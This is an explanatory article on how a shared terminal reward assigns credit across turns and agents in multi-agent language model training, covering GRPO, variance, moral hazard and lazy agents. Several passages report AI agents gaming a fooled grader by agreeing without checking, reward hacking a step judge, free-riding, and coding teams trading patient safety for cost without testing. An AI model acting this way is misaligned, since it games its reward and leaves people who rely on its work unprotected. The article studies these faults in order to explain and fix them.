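# Assigning credit to individual turns in multi-agent language model training

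## How one final reward trains every turn of a dialogue

A language model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over several steps. Developers increasingly have a few such agents work on the same task by exchanging messages. For example, one agent writes code while another writes tests for it, or a planner splits up a research question and other agents search. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can improve the team as a whole. The agents attempt a task, a grader scores the final result, and a training rule adjusts the model so that text from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The grader is often a short program that runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one, and it typically returns a single number, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt may include dozens of messages from several agents, some useful and others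 idle or harmful. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each agent or message contributed to the result.

Here, a *turn* is one complete message by one agent. It counts as a single decision, although the model generates it in many small pieces (tokens). A *run*, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one whole dialogue from the task to the final output. A *terminal reward* is a number given once, at the end of a run. A *shared reward* is a terminal reward that every agent receives in full and unchanged.

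Training on such a reward can fail in two ways. The reward may measure the team's work accurately but be credited to the wrong turns, so that an agent learns to repeat turns that didn't help. Or the grader may reward something nobody wanted. Better credit assignment fixes the first problem but not the second, because even a perfect division of credit would train the agents to produce the unwanted result more efficiently.

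Training whole teams is fairly new. In September 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that most work on research agents still trained only the planner, because training the entire hierarchy end to end was not yet practical. Several 2026 projects train every member. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, gives every local decision in a run the same credit, computed from that run's reward. *s³* (2026) gives the same credit to every token a team member generates and masks out the text the member received, so no agent learns to reproduce its partners' words. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains all its agents on one collective signal, and notes that few other methods leave the shared reward unchanged; the rest either freeze the workers and train the planner, or estimate each agent's contribution. The plain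 shared reward is still the place to start, because estimates of each agent's contribution are attempts to improve on it.

### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and hence to every possible message. Reinforcement learning calls this rule a *policy* and writes it $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, the probability of turn $a$ after the dialogue so far, $h$, under the model's parameters $\theta$. A *policy gradient* method samples a message, waits for the reward $R$, and then moves the parameters a small step along

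$$R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

The second factor is the update direction that makes this message more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for what the message says or why the run succeeded.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this raw rule reinforces whatever happened in a successful run and ignores failed runs. It works better with a *baseline*, a score subtracted from every reward. If a team succeeds at a task 70% of the time, a baseline of 0.7 makes a success count +0.3 and a failure −0.7. The difference estimates the *advantage*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as how much better a specific action is than the average action in the same situation.

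Nobody knows the 70% in advance, of course. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and let the model attempt each question many times, with the average reward of those attempts as the baseline. The result, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, is the default in most of the multi-agent papers collected by Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. For a group of $G$ runs on the same task with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, run $i$ receives the advantage

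$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. Every token in the run gets this same number. When a single model answers a maths question, that means every token of one answer. When a team is at work, it means every token of every turn of every agent. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question; *DecArena* uses groups of 8 runs. Implementations usually add a cap on how far one update can move the policy and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but neither of these decides how credit reaches a turn.

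### A Drafter and a Checker

In an invented example, two agents answer questions together. The Drafter writes an answer, which is right 60% of the time. Half of the time, the Checker checks the draft. It corrects half of the wrong drafts it checks and never makes a right one wrong. The other half of the time, it agrees without checking. The grader scores only the final answer and gives both agents a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

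A run with a real check succeeds 80% of the time, because 60% of drafts are already right and half of the other 40% are corrected. A run with mere agreement succeeds only when the draft is already right, which is 60% of the time. The team's average success rate is 70%.

Suppose the trainer samples four runs on one question and gets this group:

| Run | Draft | Checker | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
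| 1 | right | agrees | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | right | agrees | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | wrong | checks and repairs it | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | checks and misses the error | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433, so each success scores 0.25/0.433 = +0.58 and the failure scores −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The update applies these scores to every turn in the run. It makes both turns where the Checker agreed without checking more likely, along with the successful check in run 3 and the wrong draft that check repaired. The largest adjustment is to run 4, whose turns become less likely even though the Checker acted correctly and the run failed by chance. The two checks total −1.15 and the two agreements +1.15, so this group wrongly pushes the Checker toward agreeing instead of checking.

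That result is not rare. Of all groups with two checks and two agreements, only 46% favour checking, while 15% favour agreeing and 39% favour neither because both kinds of run succeed equally often.

Credit assignment has to identify both the agent that made the difference and the turn at which it did so. In the example each agent speaks once, so identifying the agent also identifies the turn. In a longer dialogue, a Checker might raise a correct objection in its second message and drop it in its fourth, and knowing that the Checker was responsible for the failure would not show which message was at fault. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the length of agent runs as 10 to more than 100 turns, and one coding setup that the survey cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If the whole run receives a single credit, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty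 as dozens of correct actions after it.

### What the average contains

A single group of runs can mislead, but the average over training matters more. If the advantage is simply the reward minus 0.7, without the division, a checking turn scores +0.3 in 80% of runs and −0.7 in the other 20%, which averages +0.1. An agreeing turn scores +0.3 in 60% of runs and −0.7 in 40%, which averages −0.1. The gap of 0.2 equals the difference a check makes to the team's chance of success, so the shared reward favours checking by the right amount, even though the training rule uses no information about who deserved credit.

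Still, 60% of lazy agreements earn a reward and 20% of real checks earn a penalty. How much experience does it take for the average to show through? Compare *n* runs of each kind. The variance of the reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with a check and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 without, so the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(0.40/*n*). The gap of 0.2 equals two standard errors when *n* is 40. That makes 80 runs, or ten groups of eight, before the benefit of checking stands out from chance in the usual statistical sense. (A trainer does not run significance tests, and many small noisy steps can add up to a good direction even though none of them is trustworthy alone. The 40 is a gauge of how blurred the signal is, and nothing magical happens at the 41st run.)

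The same reward is a much clearer signal for the Drafter. A right draft always ends in success, while a wrong one does so only if the Checker checks it and the repair works, which happens 25% of the time. The gap in success rate is 0.75, compared with 0.2 for the Checker, and can be seen in a handful of runs. The clarity of a shared reward depends on the agent's position, because the Drafter's work nearly decides the outcome, while the Checker's makes a difference only in the 40% of runs that begin with a wrong draft.

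### Why the shared reward is unbiased

That the averages came out right owes nothing to the choice of numbers. Let $J$ be the team's expected reward. A run $\tau$ consists of turns $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and the agent that speaks at turn $t$, call it $i(t)$, chooses its message given the dialogue so far, $h_t$. The probability of the whole run is a product:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{i(t)}(a_t \mid h_t) \;\times\; (\text{factors from the task and the tools}).$$

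Now ask how $J$ changes when one agent, $k$, changes its own parameters $\theta_k$ and everyone else stays put. $J$ is the sum of $P(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible runs, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

$$\nabla_{\theta_k} J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_k} P(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\log P(\tau)\big].$$

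The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only agent $k$'s own turns in that sum depend on $\theta_k$. What the partners wrote and what the tools returned drops out:

$$\nabla_{\theta_k} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t:\,i(t)=k}\nabla_{\theta_k}\log\pi_k(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Plain shared-reward training computes the bracket from a single run by multiplying the full team reward by the usual direction for each of agent $k$'s turns. The result is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient of the team's performance. In the example, if the Checker checks with probability *q*, the team succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.2*q*, so the slope is 0.2. The formula gives the same slope, as 0.8 from the checking turns minus 0.6 from the agreeing turns.

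Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that agents can each learn separately from a common payoff, without knowing what the others chose, and still make the same updates at every step as a central learner that adjusts them all together. The result covers agents that see different parts of the world and have limited memory. It requires that the agents learn simultaneously and that each draws its actions from its own policy.

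Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, provided that the baseline does not depend on the turn it helps to score. The probabilities of all possible messages always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline term contributes nothing on average. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the baseline may even depend on what the other agents did, which makes counterfactual baselines possible (discussed later, under comparisons with what would have happened otherwise). GRPO's group average violates the condition slightly, because it includes the run being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only multiplies the advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G*, or three quarters in a group of four, which the learning rate can offset.

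The derivation covers turns as well as agents, since the sum runs over each turn of agent $k$ separately. MAGRPO, a shared-reward version of GRPO for teams that *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses for comparison, credits each turn with the rewards that come after it. When the only reward comes at the end of the dialogue, it follows every turn, so all turns receive the same credit.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that, for single agents that use tools over many turns, spreading the final advantage evenly worked better than concentrating it on turns picked by a heuristic, because concentration leaves the other turns with too little training signal. The comparison deliberately added no new information about the turns, so it is evidence against guessing which turns deserve credit, but weaker evidence against methods that measure each turn's contribution.

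An unbiased gradient can still leave a team stuck with a poor result, because it only describes how to improve from where the team currently stands, given what the partners currently do. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 5 and a joint branch where the reward is 10 if both agents then pick the same action and −10 if they do not. While the second agent picks more or less at random, the first does better on the safe branch. Once the first always goes there, the second agent's choice never affects the reward, so it has no incentive to settle on one action, and the team stays at 5 even though both gradients are correct.

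### Noise from teammates

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, and in a team much of the noise comes from other agents' work. In the example, when the Checker merely agrees, the draft alone decides the reward, so all of the variance of 0.24 comes from the Drafter. When the Checker checks, the variance is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from the draft and the rest from whether the repair succeeds. The Drafter therefore contributes 0.30 of the combined 0.40, or three quarters. If the Checker's credit could exclude that share, about 10 runs of each kind would be enough instead of 40.

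Kuba and colleagues put a general bound on this. They compare an estimate that uses the result of what all the agents actually did with one that uses the result averaged over everything the teammates might have done. For a team of $n$ agents, the variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any one agent's action can have given what the others do; $B$ bounds the size of the agent's own log-probability gradient; and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The excess can therefore grow in proportion to the number of teammates. This is only an upper bound, but other work also finds linear growth. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance as the agent's own exploration plus $(N-1)$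 times a teammate's share, and checks the linear growth in a simulated congestion game. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, find linear growth for teams that act one after another, as language model pipelines do. In their account, the shared signal is correct in expectation, but the other agents' randomness obscures each agent's effect.

With a pass-or-fail grader, the variance of the 0/1 reward cannot exceed 0.25, however many agents take part, but the signal shrinks as more agents join. If five more agents in the example handle the answer after the Checker, and each ruins one good answer in ten, the success rates fall to 47% with a check and 35% without. The gap falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and the number of runs needed rises from 40 to about 137. With ten such agents, it rises to about 300. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017)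 describes an extreme case, a toy team whose members each choose between two actions. The chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the size of the team, even though the variance of the gradient also falls.

A turn's effect on the final reward can also become harder to detect when a partner improves. If training raises the Drafter's accuracy from 60% to 95%, a check of the same quality as before adds only 2.5 percentage points to the team's success rate, and detecting its benefit takes about 460 runs of each kind, up from 40.

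GRPO adds to this noise by comparing runs within a group. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) argues that this comparison is fair only if all the responses answer the same prompt. The four runs in the table start from the same question, but by the time the Checker speaks, two Checkers have received a correct draft and two a wrong one. Comparing them with the group average therefore ranks the Checkers partly by the drafts they received. Zhang's survey of agent teams argues informally that, under uniform credit, the signal for any single decision also becomes harder to tell from noise as runs grow longer, but it doesn't give a rate.

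Training every turn on one final reward adds noise, but more runs can average it out. This plain method has done better than the theory might suggest in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the older study of several agents that learn at once by trial and reward. *Avalon-M1* cites results on StarCraft benchmarks where agents with shared parameters, trained by PPO on the team reward alone, matched methods with elaborate credit schemes. Those games took little compute to repeat, whereas a run of 64 language model turns takes a lot. If noise is the only problem, the case for better credit assignment in dialogues therefore rests largely on saving compute.

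### What bends the direction

More runs do not fix an update that is wrong on average. The proof above covers the plain reward minus a baseline, but methods used in practice differ from this in several ways.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Within one task this changes only the size of the update, but across tasks it changes the training objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) observed that tasks on which nearly all runs succeed, or nearly all fail, have small standard deviations and so receive extra weight. Bay and Yearick show that, for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, training maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. This curve is steep near 0 and 1, so training can favor a change that lowers average success. Suppose a change in the Checker's style raises success on easy tasks from 95% to 98% and lowers it on an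 equal number of middling tasks from 50% to 46%. Average success drops by half a point, but on the arcsine scale the gain is 0.17 and the loss is 0.08, so normalized training favors the change. Training a team also requires choosing whose rewards go into the mean and standard deviation. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found training steadier with separate statistics for each agent than with one global pair.

Groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails cause a related skew, because all their advantages are zero and they produce no update. At the example's 70% success rate, this happens to a quarter of all groups of four. On Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the group average is an unbiased baseline over all groups, but a biased one once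 these groups are excluded. In the example, it averages 61% in the remaining groups of four, where the true rate is 70%. They conclude that correct answers to hard questions get too little credit and wrong answers to easy ones too small a penalty. However, the excluded groups would have contributed nothing anyway, so for plain mean-centred advantages their absence cannot change which turns training favours on a given task. It changes only the relative weight of tasks, and only if the trainer refills the batch with other groups.

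Length affects training in two ways. First, many implementations divide each response's update by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. The counterpart in dialogues is dividing by the number of turns, which matters for free-riding. Second, developers deliberately penalize length. *s³* multiplies the reward for success by a factor for token use, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to *Avalon-M1*, adds a latency penalty to the team's reward. A real check takes more text than "looks good to me". If the penalty takes more than a quarter off the reward of a successful checked run, checking earns less than 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the gradient starts to favour agreement. *DecArena* makes its efficiency reward conditional on success to discourage agents from gaming it. That stops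 a team from profiting by failing quickly, but it would not stop this Checker, because agreeing with a right draft is both quick and successful. The credit assignment is correct either way, and whether the outcome counts as a fault depends on whether the developers meant to penalize checking that much.

GRPO also does not correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader is a language model that reads the whole dialogue, and that a confident agreement at the end leads it to pass some wrong answers, though it still fails every wrong answer that follows a real check. The average reward for agreeing is then 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of wrong answers that pass when the Checker agrees. Once that share exceeds one half, agreeing is rewarded more than checking. The shared reward is still an unbiased guide to what the grader rewards, so extra runs or a finer division of credit would only make the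 Checker learn sooner to agree without checking.

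## Free-riding and lazy agents

An agent free-rides when it contributes little but receives reward that others earned. Economists and machine learning researchers both use the term, but for problems with different causes. In economics, a team member holds back because their share of the proceeds is too small to justify the work. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), an agent can fall idle even when it receives the team's whole reward and faces no penalty for effort. Raising an agent's share can solve the economic problem but not the MARL one, because the agent already receives the full reward.

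### When a share does not pay for the work

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and each check raises the team's chance of success by 0.2 but gives the Checker a reward penalty of 0.15, perhaps for the tokens it uses. The team gains 0.05 overall. If two agents split the reward equally, the Checker gets only 0.1 of the increase and loses 0.05 after the penalty. If both agents receive the full reward, the Checker gets 0.2 and gains 0.05 after the penalty. Equal splits work even less well in larger teams. With ten agents, the penalty would have to be less than 0.02 for the Checker to benefit from checking.

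*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) gives the general result. If team members choose their own effort, nobody can observe it, and they divide exactly what the team produces, then no way of dividing the output gives every member a reason to put in the effort that would be best for the team.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. Let member $i$ put in effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$, let $x$ be the team's output, and let $s_i(x)$ be the member's pay. The best effort levels maximize output minus everyone's costs, which requires $\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'(a_i)$. The member, however, compares the cost with its own pay and stops where $s_i'(x)\,\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'(a_i)$. The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so every member would have to receive the whole of any extra output. But the payments add up to $x$, so their slopes add up to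 1 and cannot each equal 1 when there are two or more members. Pay that jumps at certain outputs does not help either. If output drops slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by about the full loss. With $n$ members, the cuts would total about $n$ times the loss, but they must add up to the loss itself because the payments always add up to $x$.

(The example leaves more room than the theorem, because the Checker either checks or doesn't. A split that gave the Checker more than three quarters of the reward would make checking pay, provided the Drafter works hard for the remaining quarter.)

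A team can escape the result by sometimes paying out less than it produces. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed sum if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. Somebody outside the team has to keep the difference, and UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives a venture capitalist as an example of such a "budget-breaker". VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* adds that such a harsh penalty stops working when the link between effort and outcome is uncertain, as it is for the Drafter and Checker, who fail 20% of the time even when both do their jobs.

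A trainer faces no such budget, because the reward is a number that can be copied in full to every agent. A shared reward gives every agent a slope of exactly 1, which the proof requires and a partnership cannot give to all its members. Holmström's kind of free-riding therefore arises only if the designer both divides the reward and penalizes each agent for its own effort. Dividing the reward without the penalty would be harmless under GRPO, because halving all the rewards also halves their standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged.

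### Idle on full pay

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how an agent can become lazy when each agent is trained on the full team reward. After one agent learns something useful, its partner's experiments get in the way and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the partner from acting. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded by the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and gets no more practice.

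The same can happen to a Checker that starts out unskilled. Suppose its early checks repair one wrong draft in ten and spoil one right draft in five. The team then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% of checked runs, compared with 60% when the Checker simply agrees. The gradient correctly favours agreement, and once checks become rare, the Checker has few chances to improve. Even a competent Checker can become idle as the Drafter improves. If it repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones, checking raises the success rate by 17 percentage points when the Drafter is right 60% of the time, but lowers it by about 2 points when the Drafter is right 95% of the time.

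Better credit assignment offers limited help here. Credit for individual turns would distinguish checks that repaired a draft from checks that spoiled one, so the Checker might improve faster while it still checks. But an unskilled check would still receive −0.08 on average, because it lowers the team's chances of success. The Checker needs practice that the team reward doesn't encourage, such as separate training on drafts with known errors.

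Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to partial observability: each agent sees only part of the situation. This plausibly makes the problem worse in their grid worlds, where players see only a few squares around them, but the same problem arises in the soccer example even if both players see the whole field. In one of their tasks, two players carry items back through a single narrow corridor. One player still became lazy when the researchers used their own method, which learns to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. The laziness disappeared when the two players also shared one set of network weights, since whatever one player learned, the other could do too.

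That remedy seems promising for language models, because developers often train a single model to play every role. But if each role has different instructions, the same weights can still produce an agent that contributes under one prompt and a lazy one under another.

### A reasoner that stops reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, an earlier system for solving maths problems. A planner, called the meta-thinking agent, breaks up the problem and comments on progress. A reasoner carries out the steps, and the two alternate until the planner declares the work finished. Both are the same model with different instructions. The grader scores only the final answer, and training gives every turn in the run the same GRPO advantage.

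In one run, the agents had to find how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. Instead of planning, the planner worked out the answer itself. It noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank message, then repeated 2,520 as the final answer when the planner closed the discussion. With Dr. MAMR, the researchers' corrected training method, the planner asked which letters were repeated and the reasoner found both.

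To measure laziness beyond single cases, Zhang and colleagues test how much each message affects the next one. They stop the model from drawing on one message by blocking attention to its words in every layer, then compare the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. The message's influence is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which measures how far apart the probability distributions are. Before ReMA training, the planner and reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero while the planner's grew, so the imbalance must have come from training.

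The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, ReMA training lowered the score from 75.0 to 74.4, a difference of three problems. Instructions that forbade blank or trivial replies raised it to 75.6 and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it. Across seven benchmarks, the trained team averaged 51.97, against 50.24 for the untrained one. It still did worse than the same 7-billion-parameter model trained alone with GRPO, which averaged 55.08. Dr. MAMR averaged 58.43. It led the single agent by 2.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gains came on the harder benchmarks, and the single agent scored slightly higher on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

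### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to a detail of the training formula. ReMA averages the update over the turns of a run, so that long dialogues do not dominate training. If $Z_t$ is the update a turn would otherwise contribute and $T$ is the number of turns in the run, the turn contributes

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

The theorem compares a short run of $T_S$ turns with a longer one of $T_L$ turns that begins the same way and earns the same reward. The turn in the short run receives a larger update than its counterpart in the long run unless $Z_t$ is at least $T_L/T_S$ times as large in the long run. For example, if the runs have 2 and 6 turns and $Z_t$ is equal, the short run's turn receives an update three times as large. In the first 20 steps of training, runs with blank or copied messages were shorter than the others.

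The theorem concerns the size of the update, whose direction depends on whether the run succeeded. When both runs fail, Zhang and colleagues' inequality implies that the shorter one gets the larger penalty, because its negative advantage is divided by fewer turns, though they write the opposite. Dividing by turns therefore favours shorter successful runs and longer failed ones, the same pattern that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found for dividing by tokens.

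Whether this makes an agent lazy depends on how well the run is already going. Suppose half of the Drafter's answers look sound and are right 90% of the time, while the other half look doubtful and are right 30% of the time. That keeps its overall accuracy at 60%. As before, a check repairs half of the wrong drafts, the Checker checks half the time, and the baseline is 0.7. Let a run with mere agreement take 2 turns and a run with a check take 4:

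| Draft looks | Checker | Success rate | Average advantage | Divided by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | agrees | 90% | +0.20 | +0.100 |
| sound | checks | 95% | +0.25 | +0.063 |
| doubtful | agrees | 30% | −0.40 | −0.200 |
| doubtful | checks | 65% | −0.05 | −0.013 |

Without the division, checking is the better choice for both kinds of draft. With it, the Checker still learns to check doubtful drafts, but it learns to accept sound-looking ones without checking, even though one in ten of them is wrong and a check would catch half of those. The turn-count bias can therefore make an agent lazy when its partner usually does well. This fits a reasoner working under a planner that can solve many of the problems alone, but the bias is a less convincing explanation for blank messages on problems where the planner usually fails.

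This fault counts as misattribution, since the reward is accurate and the formula distorts how much each turn learns from it. The repair is to delete the division. Dr. MAMR does so and makes two additions: a bonus for influential messages, and a restart, with which the reasoner discards its earlier messages and begins again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Zhang and colleagues removed each change in turn, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the plain average of the four benchmarks:

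| Training | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 | 50.0 |
| without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 | 47.2 |
| with division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 | 45.0 |
| without the influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 | 43.6 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 | 41.0 |
| single agent (GRPO) | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 | 46.2 |

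Without either the turn-count fix or the influence bonus, the team drops below the single agent again. Some of these differences are tiny. AIME24 has 30 problems, so 20.00 against 13.33 is six correct answers against four. OlympiadBench is much larger, though, and shows the same order. The model first learned the restart from examples written by GPT-4o, so part of the gain from restarting may come from those examples instead of from better credit assignment.

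### Paying for influence

The influence bonus uses a cheaper measure than blocking attention. For each message, the trainer removes it from the dialogue and recomputes the probability of the message that actually came next. It then averages the result over similar messages in other runs, so that the score depends less on wording. The formula in the paper is

$$\Delta\ell = \log p_{\text{mask}} - \log p_{\text{full}},$$

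where $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability with the message in place and $p_{\text{mask}}$ the probability without it. The trainer rescales the average and adds it to the advantage with a weight of 0.1.

The printed formula has the wrong sign. If a reply has a probability of 0.6 with the message and 0.2 without it, the message clearly mattered, yet $\Delta\ell = \log(0.2/0.6) \approx -1.1$. Adding that to the advantage would penalize influential messages and reward ignored ones. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, and no step in the appendix reverses it. The reasoner's influence grew during Dr. MAMR training, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the code, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should flip the sign.

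Even with the right sign, influence is different from help. A planner's wrong instruction has a lot of influence if another agent follows it. So does a planner's message that the reasoner merely copies, because the copy would be very unlikely without the original. The bonus therefore rewards the planner when the reasoner copies it, and this copying is part of the problem the bonus is meant to solve. An agent could also raise its score by dictating how the next message should begin. And because the measure covers only the effect on the next message, a warning in turn 2 that prevents an error in turn 8 may get no bonus.

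The small weight limits the harm as long as the outcome provides a training signal. But when every run in a group succeeds or every run fails, only the influence bonus and the occasional restart reward remain, so the model learns to be influential whether or not that improves the answer. Counterfactual methods such as CCPO, discussed later, avoid this by estimating how the reward would have changed.

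Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps. Training collapsed within about 30 updates, which they attributed to reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problem. The collapse may instead have come from their formula, which adds the judge's score to the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities rather than to the advantage. GRPO stops reinforcing a successful message once that ratio is too high but keeps penalizing a failed one, so adding a positive score to the ratio could switch off learning from success and leave only the penalties. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against scoring turns.

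### Laziness without team training

Agents can also neglect shared work when nobody has trained them as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Claude model with a team of nine copies, one project manager and eight coders, on the same programming tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to meet both targets. The researchers compared how much safety the single model and the team each gave up to lower costs.

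With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Coders tended to finish their own module and leave the whole program to somebody else, a pattern that psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*.

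Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 percentage points higher than the team. With testing, noticing and fixing held constant, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not assign the behaviours, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its reading. On the second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

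The study shows that instructions dividing up the work can also leave an agent idle, so idleness in a trained team does not prove that the training reward was at fault. In ReMA, the evidence does point to training, since the reasoner contributed before training and stopped during it. A developer who has not measured the untrained team cannot tell which caused the idleness.

Changing role assignments helped more than asking for general vigilance. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's files, raised the team's score by 26 points on average, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. On the recommender task, where the gap was 12 points, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, and the lead and specification together added 8.5.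 None of these changes involved a reward, which suggests checking the role prompts of a team in training before redesigning how credit is assigned.

### Free-riding or nothing to add

A Checker that reads a correct draft carefully and approves it writes the same "looks good" as one that never read it, and in 60% of runs agreement is the correct response. An agent's silence, lack of influence or low reward therefore cannot establish that it is free-riding. Sunehag and colleagues include a game in which one player scores 10 points for each apple and the other scores only 1. The second player should leave the apples to its partner and clear a path through the lemons, which cost the team points. Its own score is then lower than if it had done nothing, even though its partner could not reach the apples without it.

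A better test is to change the agent's input. If a developer plants five errors in the drafts, a Checker that catches half of all errors will miss all five only about 3% of the time, while a lazy one will miss them every time. The planted errors have to resemble the Drafter's real ones, or the Checker may learn to spot only the planted kind. The developer can also give the same model the whole task alone, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. A model that tests the program when working alone but not in a team has the skill and isn't using it there.

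When the Drafter is right 95% of the time, a Checker that never spoils a correct draft adds only 0.025 to the success rate. If each check reduces the team's reward by 0.15, the team does better when the Checker doesn't check. Free-riding is therefore best judged against the net gain an agent could have added. A training bonus for activity itself will push agents to act even when this lowers the team's reward.

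### Paying every agent to contribute

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, approach free-riding through incentives. Their method, MAC-SPGG, builds on the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits everybody. The language models speak once each, in a fixed order, and the last message is the team's answer. Agent $i$ receives

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(C < B) + \gamma_c\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

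Here $\ell_i$ is the agent's own cost, $C$ the score of the final answer and $n$ the number of agents. Each agent receives a share $\rho/n$ of the final score, and a penalty $P$ if that score misses the threshold $B$. The last term, which is the new incentive, multiplies the final score by $c_i$, an evaluator's score for the agent's own message, and is weighted by $\gamma_c$.

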